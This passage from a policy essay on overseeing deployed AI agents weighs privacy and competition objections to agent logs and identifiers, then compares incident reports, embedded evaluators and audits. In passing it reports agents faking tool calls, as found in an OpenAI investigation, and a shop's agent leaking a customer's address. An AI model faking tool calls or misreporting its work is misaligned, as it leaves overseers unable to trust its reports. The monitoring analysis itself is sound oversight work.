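Chan and colleagues raise a privacy objection to their own proposals: as agents do more of a person's work, their logs reveal more of that person's life. A log may contain medical appointments, bank transfers and private letters, and a government or company could use it for surveillance. Businesses have similar worries about trade secrets, and some pay for services that keep no logs. Logs also attract thieves, since they may hold everything the agent read.

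Chan and colleagues reply that the amount of data collected should depend on the risk. A monitor can check an action and then discard the data, which protects privacy but leaves no record to investigate later. A company that keeps logs can give outsiders only totals or records with names removed, and reserve identifiable records for investigators who can show a need. Weekly totals would show that the shop's agent had begun to handle invoices, but not which customer's address it had leaked.

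This reply works well for common uses but less well for rare ones. Anthropic left small groups of similar tool calls out of its usage study to protect customers, and a new use usually begins as a small group. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) mentions studying agents on test tasks instead of real ones as another way to protect privacy. But researchers who write the tasks themselves learn nothing about the jobs that users have invented. The shop has an easier problem than a government or a model developer, because it already holds its customers' orders and messages and can inspect its own logs without giving anyone new access.

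The other main objection concerns competition. If banks and websites served only agents with approved identifiers, customers would have to use agents from companies that could get approval. There might be few such companies, and they might collect more data than their customers wanted. Companies that rent out computing power could also monitor the agents running on their machines, but a few companies dominate that market, so they could watch much of society.

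Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent, according to Staufer and colleagues. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching content for a user is just like a human assistant. A retailer has a legitimate interest in knowing what is placing orders on its site. But once it can recognise another company's shopping agent, it can also block the agent for commercial reasons.

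Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, free software for adding identifiers and independent bodies to certify them. They cite Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections common. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. These measures would make it easier for small companies to take part, though a website could still turn away a certified agent. Voluntary standards would also do little about malicious users, who have good reason to leave identifiers off. A compulsory rule seems justified for the most dangerous services even if it reduces competition, but the case is much weaker for ordinary online shops.

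### Scrutiny from outside

Limits and logs depend on the companies involved acting on what they find. Outsiders can add pressure through incident reports, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working within AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

| Mechanism | Does it reveal a new use? | Does it act before harm? | Who bears the cost? |
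|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, once the use has gone wrong and someone has noticed | Too late for the first victim, but perhaps in time for others | The reporting company, in staff time and bad publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | Mainly uses inside the AI company | Yes, if their findings can delay a release | The AI company, and whoever pays the evaluators |
| Audits | Only uses that exist when the auditors look | Yes, if the company has to fix what they find | The audited company, and probably its customers |

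Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. They are most useful when companies agree on what to report, and the US agencies' definition of a control incident may help with that. Outsiders also need a way to report problems. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a reward scheme or reporting channel for security flaws. Eight agents had known incidents or reported security concerns, but this is a poor measure of which ones are safest. An agent can have a clean record because it has few users or no way to report a problem. Voluntary reporting may also make a company that reports honestly look worse than one that stays silent.

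Embedded evaluators can examine agents that never appear in a public index. Staufer and colleagues note that systems used only inside AI companies are much more opaque than the products they studied. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI gives some idea of what such access can achieve. They found faked tool calls that no benchmark score would have shown, but they began only after the attack on Hugging Face. Permanent evaluators inside the company might have acted on the warning signs in May. The value of the pledges will depend on whether evaluators can choose their own questions, see models before release and publish findings that the company dislikes.

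The value of an audit also depends on what the auditors examine. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had a documented compliance standard, so certificates are already much more common than published safety results. Many of these standards cover how a company protects its data and controls access to it. A platform could meet such a standard even if a shop's agent built on it, using access the shop had properly granted, emailed a customer's address to a stranger. Auditors would learn more by running a sample of agents as customers have set them up, including those that work without approval.

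Even then, an audit of the model's developer or the platform would not show that the shop had given its agent invoices the week before. The shop can find that out by counting the kinds of work in its log each week. It should have an employee approve the agent's work on any new kind of task until it has checked enough cases to know how often the agent gets them wrong.
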